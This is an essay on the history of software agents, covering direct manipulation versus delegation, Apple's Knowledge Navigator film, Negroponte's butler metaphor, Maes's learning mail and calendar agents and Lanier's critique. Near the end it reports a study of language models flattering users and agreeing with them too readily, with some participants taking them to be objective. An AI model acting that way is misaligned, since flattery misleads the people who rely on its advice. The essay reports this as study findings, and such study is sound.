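The most direct test came from Ballas and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty people followed a target with a joystick while also classifying aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. Whenever the target became harder to follow, the computer took over the classifying and later handed it back. The researchers wanted to know how quickly people could resume classifying, a question worth asking about any kind of delegation.

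They built four interfaces by combining two displays with two input methods. One display was a moving map, meant to have low semantic distance, and the other was a table of figures, meant to have high semantic distance. People responded either by touching the display, for high engagement, or by using a keypad, for low engagement. With the map and touchscreen, people made their first decision after the handover about as fast as their seventh. With either of the mixed designs, they were clearly slower at first. With the table and keypad, they were slow on both decisions. People who had the map also felt more aware of the situation when they took over again.

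That fits the theory, but only five people used each interface, and across all decisions the four designs did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. When people only had to confirm a colour, they resumed more smoothly with the table, which the researchers had not expected from the theory. The researchers also found distance and engagement hard to define and to separate. Their table had been carefully designed for the task, so it must have reduced semantic distance too, and they could not say by how much.

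Psychologists have since tried to measure the sense of control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a measure based on people's tendency to judge the gap between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it was. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, the judged gap grew as the level of automation rose, and people's ratings of their own control changed with it. But the measure captures only how much control people feel they have, and it suits events within a second of each other better than work delegated for an afternoon. It may not suit computer partners at all, since *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that it tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer.

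More often, researchers use the theory as a vocabulary. In *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, Faraji, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) used its terms to describe what was wrong with chat. They then had 20 educators write course outlines with a copy of ChatGPT's interface and two alternatives. An interface with ready-made commands scored 86.75 out of 100 for usability, against 69.00 for chat. A version in which people wrote their own commands scored 70.75, not significantly better than chat. The highest-scoring design had buttons, an editable table and an undo function, so the result does not show which distance mattered, if any did.

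The vocabulary also has gaps. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) points out that none of the key publications defined the "object of interest" that users are supposed to act on. In the newsletter task it could be a message, a sender or the rule for choosing messages, and an interface that is direct for one may be indirect for the others. Wixon and Good had complained in 1987 that nobody could say *how much* direct manipulation a system had. The two gulfs make directness a matter of degree, but they have no units, and Hutchins, Hollan and Norman said they knew of no way to measure the trade-offs. A designer can use their theory to see that the agent saves the user a lot of clicking but stops them from seeing each message, but not to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

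## Early visions of computing by delegation

The idea of a program that takes a goal and works out the details is decades older than any product that could do it. The usual account of its origin comes from Alan Kay's 1984 *Scientific American* article "Computer Software". Kay had done as much as anyone for direct manipulation, since his group at Xerox had developed overlapping windows. He credited John McCarthy with conceiving the agent in the mid-1950s and Oliver Selfridge with coining the term a few years later, when both were at MIT. They had in mind a program, which Kay called a "soft robot", that could carry out the steps towards a goal and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck.

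In a 1958 paper, McCarthy described a program he hoped to write, the Advice Taker. In his example, a man is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. Given some facts about desks, homes and cars, the program should deduce that he has to walk to his car and drive. People would improve the program by telling it more facts instead of rewriting it.

Kay recalled in an interview that McCarthy thought people would need such a thing because he expected networks to supply information much as power lines supply electricity. McCarthy thought users would want help from something that was expert at finding things, even if it was less clever than they were. Kay reached the same conclusion in 1990. Nobody would spend hours looking through hundreds of networks, he wrote, so "we want to indirectly manage agents, not directly manipulate objects". Maes later made essentially the same argument about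 the web, which most people had not yet seen when Kay wrote.

### From partner to servant

While McCarthy's program needed facts about the world, Negroponte, who had trained as an architect, was more interested in what a machine could learn about its user. In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), he imagined a computer that would follow an architect's way of designing, pick up their habits of speech and build a model to predict what they would say next. At this stage he saw the machine as a partner with opinions of its own, and he hoped architect and machine would arrive at ideas that neither could have had alone.

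According to *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*, a report of one of his later talks, he thought a computer should know its user as husbands and wives know each other, so that a wink is enough. He also said the twelve companies then working on car navigation were "all doing it wrong", because they put a display between the front seats. He thought drivers needed a substitute passenger who could read the map and warn of the next junction. This was a good example because driving occupies the eyes and hands, and direct manipulation needs both.

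### The professor and Phil

The best-known picture of such a helper is Apple's film *Knowledge Navigator*, which lasts a little over five minutes. A professor comes into his study and opens a tablet that folds like a book. The helper, Phil, appears on the screen as a man in a bow tie and, without being asked, goes through three messages. One is from a student who wants a second extension on a paper, and another is from the professor's mother about his father's surprise party. Phil then lists the day's appointments, including a 4:15 lecture on deforestation in the Amazon.

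The professor has not prepared his lecture. He looks at last semester's notes, decides they are not enough and asks for all the new articles he hasn't read. Phil asks whether he wants only journal articles, then summarises one by the professor's friend Jill Gilbert. The professor tells Phil to contact her, but she is unavailable, so Phil leaves a message. The professor half remembers another paper, from about five years ago, by "Flemson or something". Phil works out that he means John Fleming and shows the paper's forecast, which was badly wrong.

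While the professor is collecting maps of Brazil, Phil interrupts to say that Jill is calling back. She asks whether this is one of his last-minute panics about a lecture. He denies it but hesitates over the time of the lecture, which Phil supplies. They combine her simulation of the spreading Sahara with his maps. He asks what would happen if logging decreased, and the picture changes at once. Jill agrees to answer questions from his class by video. At the end, his mother calls and Phil tells her that he is away, but she says she knows he is there.

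Searching journals is the easy part of Phil's job. Much of the rest depends on knowing the professor and having permission to act for him.

| What Phil does | What he would have to know | Permission he would need |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the unread articles | What the professor has read, including on paper | To keep a record of his reading |
| Leaves Jill a message | That the professor would want her to know he had called | To contact people in his name |
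| Interrupts him when she calls back | That her call matters more than the maps | To break into his work |
| Puts off his mother | That he would rather not talk to her now, but would in an emergency | To answer for him, and perhaps to mislead her |

*Apple's Knowledge Navigator* (Newendorp, Sanaei and colleagues, 2024) analysed the film to find out why nobody had yet built an agent that conversed like Phil. It concluded that some obstacles were technological and others came from privacy, trust, social circumstances and the business case.

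In the terms of Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, Phil makes the gulf of execution so small that "Flemson or something" will do as a command. The film leaves out the gulf of evaluation. The professor never checks whether Phil has missed an article, and has no reason to, because Phil never makes a mistake. The most scientific part of the film, in which two people combine their data and change a number to see what happens, hardly involves Phil. Apart from the spoken command, that scene could be one of Shneiderman's demonstrations of direct manipulation.

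### A wooden computer

The Knowledge Navigator film dates from 1987, as most sources say, though the 1997 debate gives 1988, the year the public first saw it. Bud Colligan, who paid for the film out of his marketing budget at Apple, recounted its history in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*. John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, first showed it in October 1987 at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education that the mainstream press did not attend. In late December, the executive due to present Apple's product strategy at the Macworld show said he would not be ready, so in January 1988 Sculley repeated his Educom talk there, with improved screens in the film. The story is set on 16 September 2011, according to Techdirt's *Did Apple Spill The Beans On Its New Voice Assistant Product* (2011), which based the date on the professor's calendar and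 a paper from 2006.

Apple had no computer like the one in its film *Knowledge Navigator*. Its best machine of 1987, the Macintosh II, had at most 8 megabytes of memory and no modem, according to Dubberly (2024) in *Making Knowledge Navigator*. The film's tablet was a wooden model that took little more than a week to build. Artists painted its screens, and an actor played Phil, the software agent. The team had six weeks and about $60,000 to make the film. Colligan wrote that it "had nothing to do with our product strategy".

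Sculley was less careful. In the version of his speech printed as *The Relationship Between Business and Higher Education* (Sculley, 1989), he said that tools for simulation and for linked text, pictures and sound "exist today", and the audience at Educom had watched live demonstrations of them. He placed agents "just a short way" into the future. They would learn a user's preferences and search strategies, then "prowl among remote databases" and bring back what the user needed. Fortune's *Intelligent assistant deja vu* (2011) counted the film among the most embarrassing episodes of Sculley's time at Apple, because he had assumed his engineers could deliver such machines soon. That is a fair reading of the speech, though harsh on a film made for one conference talk.

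Phil may have been created to meet the needs of film-making. Hugh Dubberly, who made the film with Doris Mitsch, wrote in an essay republished by Dubberly Design Office (2007) that without a talking agent the professor would have been silent, "pointing mysteriously at a screen". The team expected viewers to see at once that this was science fiction. Sculley's own sketch of the device, in his memoir, had two joysticks for "driving" through libraries of knowledge, which is much closer to direct manipulation. A conversation is easier to follow and more interesting to watch than someone dragging a slider, so films about the future of computing had a reason to favour agents whether or not agents were the better design. Several other companies, including Hewlett-Packard, Sun and AT&T, later made their own films. Kay commented that the main question was not whether the technology was probable but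 "is this the way we want to use technology?"

### Negroponte's butler

By the 1990s Negroponte had replaced his earlier metaphor of an architect's partner with that of a servant. In his book *Being Digital* (1995), he wrote that "the best metaphor I can conceive of" was "a well-trained English butler", in a passage reprinted by Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine's *The Butler Did It* (1995). The butler answers the phone, recognises the callers, knows when to disturb his employer and may tell a white lie for him.

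Such an agent needs knowledge of a subject and knowledge "about you in relation to that something", according to an extract from the book in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Negroponte gave the example of choosing a film. He asked his sister-in-law rather than a critic because she knew about both films and him, and he said people needed a digital sister-in-law.

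His other argument was that "ease of use" was the wrong goal, because many people do not want to use the machine at all. In the essay "Hospital Corners" he compared looking after computer files with making a bed, a job he was happy to leave to others. In *Agents*, a chapter subtitled "From Direct Manipulation to Delegation", Negroponte (1997) acknowledged that direct manipulation was one of the joys of life in sport, food, sex and, for some people, driving. But he asked whether readers would rather run their homes and offices with a "gaggle of well-trained butlers", along with maids, secretaries and accountants. He argued that people with money and power already live like this and do not ask for a better vacuum cleaner.

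This is a serious challenge to Shneiderman, whose experiments measured how quickly people could find a house or a chemical element but could not show whether they would have preferred someone else to do it. The challenge is strongest for jobs like making a bed, where most people agree on the result and can see at a glance whether it is right. It is weaker for choosing which messages deserve an answer, because people often discover what they think while doing it.

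Negroponte made inconsistent predictions about how far delegation would go. He told a Hewlett-Packard conference that the future of computing would be "100 per cent driven by delegating to, rather than manipulating computers". But in another extract from *Being Digital*, recorded by Elon University, he described one widespread habit as "more like direct manipulation than delegation" and predicted that it would not go away.

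### How good is the analogy?

Even before a butler learns anything about his employer, he knows that a call from a hospital is urgent because he grew up among people, an advantage he has over software. Negroponte knew that this background mattered, and Weiser (1992), in *Ubiquitous Computing and Interface Agents*, summed up Negroponte's contribution to a workshop that year as "shared context". The programs of the time had very little shared context, though a program's clever manner could hide this.

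In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson, who worked at Apple, described how people used DowQuest, a commercial news service that accepted questions in plain English but made no attempt to understand them. If someone asked about the eruption of an Alaskan volcano, it dropped the common words and ran a statistical search on the rest. Some users saw irrelevant articles in the first list, decided the system was no good and never tried it again. They missed its best feature, a second search for more articles like the good ones. Others ran the second search, saw the article they had just chosen at the top of the new list, and assumed there was nothing else to see. The program had ranked each article as most similar to itself, whereas a human assistant would not have returned the article the user had just chosen.

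Loyalty and discretion are harder still. Negroponte raised the problem himself in *Wired* in 1994 (the passage is preserved by Elon University). He was less comfortable with agents on the network than with agents at home, and remarked that "enough butlers and maids have testified against former employers". He also said that the agents people trust most know the most about them. An agent's usefulness therefore grows with its owner's exposure, and an owner who keeps secrets from it will get worse service, though Negroponte did not draw this conclusion.

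A butler also has one employer, who pays him and can dismiss him, whereas a company that supplies a software agent may have other customers. Negroponte wrote that people who know the butler have a considerable advantage over strangers, and added, "That is just fine." It is fine if those people are the employer's friends, but a traveller would have reason to object if an airline could pay for the same advantage.

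According to another extract at Elon University, he thought a collection of programs and appliances, each "pretty good at one thing" and very good at communicating with the others, was more likely than a single all-knowing agent. This would spread the work, but the programs would have to share information about their owner. It would also weaken the butler analogy on accountability, because an employer can ask a butler why he turned away the wrong visitor but may struggle to find out which of a dozen programs exchanging messages made a decision.

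The main attraction of a software butler is that a program costs almost nothing to copy, while hardly anyone has ever been able to afford a human butler. Few of the intended users have therefore ever managed a servant, and it takes practice to give clear instructions and notice when they have gone wrong. In January 1997, Maes compared agents to the students and personal assistants to whom many in her audience already delegated. The comparison suited a room full of academics, and Apple's film was also about a professor.

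In a 1992 talk, Mark Weiser of Xerox rejected the idea of modelling computers on human assistants. He quoted a description of the computer as an English butler, then asked whether a human was the right model. He called the idea "an appealing panacea, and so dangerous", and wanted computers to be more like eyeballs and hands, which people use without noticing them. In a library, for example, the right book might beep, or wall screens might direct the reader to the shelf, so that the reader would still fetch the book but would not have to search for it.

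Erickson responded by separating what an agent does from how it appears. Software that schedules meetings by its owner's rules could appear as an electronic secretary or, with the same rules, as a public calendar that shows visitors only the times they may book. Someone can therefore reject an agent presented as a butler and still want the service, though visitors have less reason to expect good judgement from a calendar.

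### Two attempts to sell it

Apple's Newton MessagePad went on sale in 1993, a year after Sculley introduced the term "personal digital assistant" for such devices. An owner could write "lunch with Bob Tuesday" on the screen and tap a button marked "Assist", and the Newton would fill in an appointment for the owner to check. This limited form of delegation depended on the Newton reading the handwriting correctly, and the first model's mistakes were widely mocked.

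General Magic, a company that began inside Apple, developed Telescript, a programming language that let people send small programs across a network to do errands on other computers. In one of the company's examples, a man who wants a particular camera sends an agent to an electronic marketplace to compare prices. Sony released a handheld device with General Magic's software in 1994, and AT&T ran a network for the agents, which it closed in 1996. Owners still used direct manipulation on the device itself, tapping pictures of a desk, a hallway and a street. The agents followed the instructions they were given. They did not watch their owners and learn their preferences, which was the ability that Negroponte's butler most needed and that Maes's group was trying to build.

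## The case for agents that learn from their users

Maes's agents started out knowing almost nothing about their users. Maes and Kozierok compared them to a new personal assistant, who is not much use at first but learns the employer's habits and gradually takes over more of the work. Maes argued that people would have to delegate to software, and that they could come to trust an agent that learned as it worked.

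### Why people would have to delegate

In her published debates with Shneiderman, Maes described a software agent as personalised, proactive, long-lived and adaptive. A description of her group's agents quoted by the online directory Internet Scout has "semi-autonomous" in place of personalised. A mail rule that someone writes by hand is arguably personalised, proactive and long-lived too, so the difference between it and an agent is largely that the agent adapts. In 1995, Maes wrote that the agents then on sale, which typically followed such rules, "barely justify the name".

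She argued for building agents because the network was vast and changing, its users were untrained, and people had to keep up with a growing number of tasks and subjects on their computers. In other parts of life, she said, people with too much work eventually have to delegate, and "there is no other solution". Computer users would likewise need extra eyes and ears to look out for things, and extra hands for jobs they had no time to do.

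Lieberman also argued that designers were adding menu items and buttons at an unsustainable rate, because a direct manipulation interface needs a separate command for each thing the program can do. An agent can do several things after a single action by the user, or after none, so it does not need a separate command for each.

Maes's conclusion is stronger than her premises support. Overloaded people also unsubscribe, ignore things or let an editor choose for them, and Shneiderman's sliders were another way to deal with overload. But she had a better argument that did not depend on overload. She told the audience that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, because she didn't want to bother with cars and didn't mind never learning about them. The example fits her own agents badly, though. A mechanic knows about engines before meeting the customer,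 but a program that learned only by watching Maes would never learn to repair an engine, because she never repairs one.

### One email, step by step

Researchers already had two ways to give an agent its knowledge, and Maes saw problems with both. Users could write rules themselves, as in Malone and Lai's system Oval, but they had to notice when a rule would help, write it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. Alternatively, a programmer could build in knowledge of the subject and the user, as in UCEgo, which helped people use the operating system Unix. This took a huge amount of work, and the agent could not adapt to one person's habits. Maes added in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (1994) that people might not trust an agent someone else had programmed, because they would not know its limits.

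Her alternative was to let the agent "program itself" by watching the user. This works only if people repeat their actions and if different people have different habits. Without repetition there is nothing to learn, and if everyone does the same thing, a programmer may as well build it in.

Suppose a user belongs to a running club and moves messages from its mailing list, unread, to a folder called "Running" to read at the weekend. A message arrives from Priya, another member, with the subject "Sunday route". The mail agent compares it with each stored message and adds up the differences between their features, weighted by importance, to get a distance. The mailing list gets a large weight if it has been a good predictor of the user's past actions. Two senders count as similar if the user has tended to treat their messages the same way. The agent calculates these weights and similarities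 from its own records at night or over lunch, because the process is slow.

With invented numbers, the five closest messages might be these:

| Stored message | Distance from the new one | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's previous route | 2 | Filed in "Running" |
| Another member's route | 4 | Filed in "Running" |
| A question to the list about shoes | 4 | Filed in "Running" |
| An offer from a running shop | 5 | Deleted |
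| An old appeal for a charity run | 20 | Filed in "Running" |

Each message gives its action a score of one divided by its distance. Filing gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/20 = 1.05 and deleting gets 1/5 = 0.2, so the agent predicts that the user will file the new message.

It then computes its confidence. It takes the distance of the closest filed message, 2, and divides it by the number of filed messages within a cut-off. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, set the cut-off at 12 for their calendar agent. Three filed messages are within it, which gives 2/3. The same calculation for the deleted message gives 5/1. The smaller the first figure is compared with the second, the higher the confidence. Finally, the agent multiplies by the share of the five messages that are within the cut-off, so that it stays cautious when it has few relevant examples:

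(1 − (2/3) ÷ (5/1)) × 4/5 ≈ 0.69

If the user has set the tell-me threshold at 0.3 and the do-it threshold at 0.8, the agent suggests filing the message and waits. The user accepts, and the agent adds the message to its stored examples. A week later Priya sends the next route, at a distance of 1 from this one. The charity appeal drops out of the closest five, and the confidence rises to (1 − (1/4) ÷ (5/1)) × 5/5, or 0.95. That is above the do-it threshold, so the agent files the message without asking.

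So after the user accepts a single suggestion, the agent can start acting without asking. The 0.95 measures how close and how consistent the past examples are, not how often the agent is right. If Priya's next message says the run starts an hour early, the agent may well file that message too, because the features Maes and Kozierok list don't include the body of the message.

Users could also teach the agent deliberately by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. The agent would treat the blank fields as matching anything. When its memory was full, it deleted the oldest examples, which also helped it keep up with the user's changing habits.

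The calendar agent used the same method to predict how the user would respond to an invitation, based on 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and the user's week. It also rated how important the user considered each colleague and topic. After a wrong prediction, it asked the user whether one of these ratings had caused the error and, if so, adjusted it. To find a time for a group, one agent asked the others to score each free slot and send their ratings of the other participants, then gave more weight to the people others rated as important. This is efficient, but each agent passes on its user's private opinions of colleagues.

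### How trust was supposed to grow

Maes and Kozierok accepted Shneiderman's argument that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was sophisticated and independent from the start. They proposed letting the agent's abilities and the user's trust grow together. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," Maes told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview preserved by Elon University. At first the user does everything and the agent watches. Then the agent shows its predictions, which the user can compare with what they were going to do. A user who finds it reliable can let it handle some things alone, such as invitations to meetings that are still some time away, but can also choose never to delegate anything.

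Because the agent kept its examples instead of condensing them into rules, it could explain a suggestion by showing the user similar messages and how the user had handled them. Kozierok and Maes also planned to give users a graph of the agent's right and wrong predictions, with its confidence in each, so that they could see where to set the thresholds.

This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but a good record only shows how well the agent handles situations like those it has already met. The agent also changes as it recalculates its weights and drops old examples, so after a few months it may not sort mail quite as the user has learned to expect.

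### What the tests measured

The published tests were small. For the calendar agent, Kozierok and Maes invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students, and wrote several months of meeting requests and each person's responses. Seven agents then tried to predict the responses. The researchers left out each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, mistakes became much rarer over time. The agents had high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. The agents also scheduled two meetings for the whole group. The first meeting's time suited everyone. The second's was less convenient for two people, but the researchers checked by hand and found no better time.

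These imaginary people were fairly easy to predict because the researchers had given each one preferences and chosen responses to fit them. Maes and Kozierok expected real users to be less consistent and agents to learn more slowly from them.

*Collaborative Interface Agents* reported a test on about 100 real email messages from each of two graduate students over three days. The newer student's agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently had suggestions, even with the tell-me threshold at only 0.1. It made several mistakes early on, and several more near the end, when a new pattern appeared. When it could consult the other student's more experienced agent, it was more confident from the beginning. This was a promising way to avoid the slow start, but the test probably overstated the benefit, because both students belonged to the agents group at MIT and filed messages from the same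 music mailing list.

All these results concern prediction. They do not show whether people got through their mail faster, felt less overloaded or trusted an agent more as it improved, which were the benefits Maes promised.

### Three misconceptions

Maes used part of her opening statement in January to correct three beliefs about agents, including the belief that they replace direct manipulation. She said no agent could predict every film she might want to see, so she would still have to look some up herself. She had sounded less accommodating in the *Wired* interview. According to Elon University, she said there of the complexity of the online world, "I don't think designing better interfaces is going to do it."

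Another was that agents must appear as characters. She said that most did not, and that most did not use natural language either. Shneiderman quoted her own prediction in response, that agents would appear as living entities with animated faces. She replied that he was quoting her group's separate work on synthetic characters, but the sentence comes from her *Scientific American* article about software agents. Even the mail clerk had a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen, with nine expressions, including surprise when the user rejected a suggestion.

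The third misconception was that agents depend on traditional artificial intelligence, by which she meant hand-built stores of knowledge and programs that reason from them. Most commercially successful agents had used machine learning or rules written by their users. Machine learning is also a kind of artificial intelligence, as Maes and Kozierok had said in 1993. She argued that an agent could be useful without understanding the world. *Interface agents*, a review of the field, sums up this approach with the maxim "a little AI goes a long way".

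### Letizia and the missing agents of Firefly

Lieberman's Letizia, one of the agents that Maes described to the audience, only makes suggestions. While the user reads a web page, Letizia searches the pages one link away, then those two links away. It compares them with a profile of the user's interests, built from words that are common in the pages they have visited but rare elsewhere. Promising pages appear in a separate window, which the user can ignore. When the user moves to another page, the search restarts from there. If someone who often reads about France and about jazz opens a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia might show them a French jazz festival a couple of links away. Lieberman admitted that the word count was "not very reliable", but the user can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, and Letizia soon makes others.

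Because Firefly matched users by taste, it needed no information about the content of films or music. If two people agree about twenty albums and one loves another, the other person will probably enjoy it too. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, an interview on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, Maes said that agents of this type were "not necessarily smart at all themselves" but let people benefit from the intelligence of others. Firefly could also recommend something the user had never heard of, which overcame a limit of agents that learn only from their own user.

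Shneiderman praised Firefly and encouraged the audience to visit the site, but said that the only sign of agents he could find there was the company's old name, Agents, Inc. He saw a "quite lovely" direct manipulation interface where people made choices by clicking. Maes replied that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. Firefly's agent had no "little cute character on the screen", but it kept track of each user's preferences, told them about other users they might want to talk to, and warned them when something of interest had changed.

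Shneiderman and Maes agreed about what Firefly did but used different tests for whether it was an agent. Shneiderman looked for something on the screen that presented itself as one, while Maes looked at how the software behaved, and Firefly meets her four criteria. Lieberman thought a program was an agent if its user saw it as an assistant, so the same program could be an agent for one person and a tool for another. By that test, Shneiderman was right that he was not looking at an agent. Others classified Firefly without calling it an agent. Downes, in *User Agents*, put it under "Websites Which Learn" and thought it was probably the prototype. An argument for or against "agents" therefore means little unless it is clear whether the program has a face, makes guesses or acts without asking.

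### Different users, or different evenings

Maes thought she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they worked on different problems. In her view, his users were professionals with well-organised data, while hers were untrained people who might spend a couple of hours a week on the disorderly web. Her description of his users fits his juvenile justice display and his laboratory's browser for 15 gigabytes of images of the human body. It does not fit his FilmFinder, which, like her Firefly, was for people choosing a film.

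Maes's early agents don't fit either. They relied on the structure of emails, which have senders and subjects, and of meetings, which have times and participants. They also learned from repetition, so someone who uses a computer for a couple of hours a week would give them much less to learn from than a graduate student with a hundred messages in three days. Maes's argument about untrained users and her argument about overload therefore apply to different people, and her learning method mainly suited the overloaded ones.

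For films, the difference was how much work the user wanted to do. FilmFinder's sliders suit someone who has a few criteria and enjoys exploring. Maes said that people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion, "rather than using 4,000 sliders". The same person might want sliders one day and a suggestion the next, so her idea of adding an agent to FilmFinder is more convincing than her division of users into two groups.

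### Understanding and control

Maes ended her opening statement with a slide giving two conditions for a successful agent. Users must be able to understand and trust it, and they must be able to hand over tasks but "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman said he might have written the slide himself, but that most work on agents did not meet its conditions.

Her own designs met the second condition fairly well. Users could set the mail clerk's thresholds, read its report, and tell it not to do something again. According to course notes from the University of Waterloo, they could also look through the information such an agent had stored and tell it to forget things. But the thresholds are awkward to use, because a user who lowers one from 0.8 to 0.7 can't easily tell which messages this will affect. The word "feel" also sets a low standard, since an agent that misfiles mail will meet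 it until the user notices.

Understanding the agents was harder. Examples can explain why an agent did something, but they are less help in predicting what it will do next, which depends on weights calculated from its whole memory. Firefly's recommendations were even harder to predict because they came from the tastes of strangers, but this mattered less because users could ignore the recommendations. Maes accepted that agents would make mistakes and kept to tasks where mistakes did little harm.

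Kasbah, her group's marketplace, came closest to meeting both conditions. Someone selling a U2 album could tell their agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of a two-month deadline. The seller could not predict the final price but knew it would be at least $9. The group had tested the system with 200 people and was setting up a trial for 15,000 at MIT. Kasbah's agents were this predictable because their owners gave them explicit instructions, which is closer to what Shneiderman wanted than to learning by observation. A designer could put similar limits on a learning agent. The calendar agent took a small step in that direction with its option to answer alone only when a meeting was some time away.

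## The charge that agents diminish their users

Maes designed agents to adapt to their users, but Lanier thought the users would end up doing most of the adapting and be worse for it. In *Agents of Alienation*, he listed some practical objections, such as advertisers bribing or hacking agents, then put them aside because believers could answer them all by promising better agents. He was enraged because, he wrote, "agents make people redefine themselves into lesser beings".

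### How people shrink to fit a program

Lanier called an agent "a way of using a program, in which you have ceded your autonomy". He argued that it differs from an ordinary filter or editor only in the user's psychology. In his view, a filter becomes an agent when its user stops trying to understand what it does, stops taking responsibility for adjusting it, and credits it with a mind of its own.

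He described what happens to that second person in five steps:

1. They defer to the program because they have heard that it is smart and autonomous.
2. They start to think of it as being like a person, much as a child does with a teddy bear.
3. They start to think of themselves as being like the computer.
4. They limit themselves to the categories and procedures in the computer, without noticing what they have lost. Music, for example, becomes whatever fits MIDI, a standard that describes it mostly as notes starting and stopping.
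5. If the software also contains a model of the user, as an agent does, they limit their own behaviour to what fits the model.

Ordinary software can therefore narrow what people make, but Lanier thought an agent narrows the people themselves. He had noticed that beginners blame themselves when a computer is hard to use, and he believed that users who were antagonistic towards computers got the best results from them. As evidence, he told readers to watch how users of Apple's Newton contort themselves to take simple notes and favour tasks that fit into a database, such as "Call Mom!"

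In *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier compared this to credit ratings. Many people already arrange their lives to improve the ratings that crude databases calculate for them, and he asked readers to imagine the same thing happening to their tastes in books, surgeons and blind dates. He also blamed programmers for calling their programs autonomous, which gives a program "the right to be quirky" and is easier than designing a good interface. Users then make allowances for the program instead of complaining, so designers never learn what is wrong with it.

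Lanier considered the reply that users could inspect and edit the agent's profile of them. He said this would satisfy him completely but leave no room for autonomy, because a user who opens the program up and changes it has "murdered the agent" and is left with a tool.

Defenders of agents could also reply that agents might one day be truly intelligent. The usual way to settle that was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Lanier objected that the judge is the most flexible part of the experiment. If judges recognize one program as a machine and a later program fools them, the machines may have become smarter, or the people may have lowered their standards. He did not think any experiment of this kind could show which had happened.

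### Do the premises hold?

Lanier's five steps begin with deference, but his credit-rating example doesn't require it. Someone who keeps an old credit card open to improve their score does so because a mortgage depends on the score, not because they think the formula is wise. This makes his fear more plausible but less specific to agents, since any program that judges people can change how they behave, whether or not they call it an agent.

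Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested something close to deference in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of language models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They asked 801 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes, in the role of the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read advice that either took their side or did not, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. People trusted the advice less when it was labelled as AI, but the label made no significant difference to how they judged their own behaviour. In a companion experiment with 804 people, a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to those judgements either.

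So a label alone does not seem to make people defer to a program, though the researchers did not compare "agent" with "filter", as a test of Lanier's argument would require. One result does support him. Flattering advice had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and some participants called the flattering models "objective" or "fair" when the models were only repeating the user's own view.

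Lanier's argument that editing destroys an agent's autonomy holds only if "autonomy" means that the user doesn't understand the program, which is how he defines it. In the ordinary sense of acting without supervision, an agent that the user can edit is still autonomous. A seller on Kasbah understood every instruction they had given, and the agent still bargained while they were asleep. In the January debate, Shneiderman quoted Maes's principle "Make the user model available to the user" and complained that most work on agents ignored it (Shneiderman and Maes). On this point, Maes and Lanier wanted much the same program but disagreed about what to call it.

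The dilemma is more serious when users can't understand the profile well enough to edit it. People can rewrite their instructions to a language-model agent, but they can't usefully edit the billions of numbers that determine how the model interprets those instructions.

One can partly solve the Turing test problem by keeping the old program and letting new judges talk to it. If they take it for a human when judges ten years earlier did not, the judges have changed. Lanier's doubt is harder to dismiss where there is no fixed standard. Suppose someone likes 60% of an agent's music suggestions in January and 90% by December. The agent may have learned their taste, or their taste may have drifted towards its suggestions. The percentages would be the same in either case.

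Lanier conceded that his objections would "surely be moot" if agents were really autonomous and perhaps even conscious. But it annoyed him when readers thought he was saying only that agents weren't good enough yet. He was attacking all agents "on the basis that they do not exist". That claim is hard to defend for programs that can write working software from a short request, because users don't have to lower their standards to see that the software runs. He also conflated whether agents are capable with whether they are conscious. And he conceded more than he needed to, since people can lose a skill by relying on a real and very capable helper.

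### The car mechanic

In her opening statement in January, Maes raised Lanier's charge that agents make users dumb and said, "To some extent it's true." If she left her car to a mechanic, she said, she would never learn about cars. But she didn't see this as a problem as long as she could always find an agent or call a motoring association, because she wanted to learn about other things.

She told Edge, adapting a remark of Marshall McLuhan's, that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. People with pocket calculators, she said, had forgotten the tricks their parents used to do sums in their heads, but she was happy to become worse at checking whether there was milk in the fridge.

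Negroponte was less accommodating. According to Lanier, he called it "irresponsible" to present the essay's argument in public "because it could mislead people". This objects to the argument's effect without showing where it goes wrong, though Lanier is the only source for the remark and may have left out the reasons. Lanier also attributed a better argument to Negroponte and Maes, that agents would be a social equaliser, giving poorer people the kind of staff that only the rich could afford. If so, frightening people away from agents would do the most harm to those who had never had an assistant. Lanier answered that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter, not more tools for the net, but someone who needs food can also need help applying for it.

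The mechanic analogy suits jobs like checking the milk. Drivers can tell whether the car is running again, many other people know how to repair it, and few drivers think of engine repair as part of their identity.

Programming is different because checking the result often requires knowing how to program. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites the researcher Storey's term "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software. If an agent wrote most of the code and nobody on the team has read it carefully, the team may have no expert to consult except the agent.

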